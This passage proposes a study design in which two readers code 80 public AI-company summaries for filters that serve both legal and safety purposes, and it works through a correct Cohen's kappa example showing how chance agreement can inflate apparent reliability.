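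The 80 public summaries listed by the AI Accountability Lab would be the easiest source to study. Two people could independently record whether each summary describes a filter that serves both legal and safety purposes, then check their answers against earlier model cards and technical reports. Standard phrases would be the main source of error, since repeated wording doesn't prove that a company used the same tool.

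Agreement between the two readers could also look better than it is. Suppose each of them marks eight of the 80 summaries as describing a shared filter, but only four of those are the same. They agree on 72 summaries, or 90 percent. With so few positive answers, however, they would agree on 82 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

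where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A score that low would be a reason to write clearer rules and read the summaries again before drawing conclusions about any of the three views.
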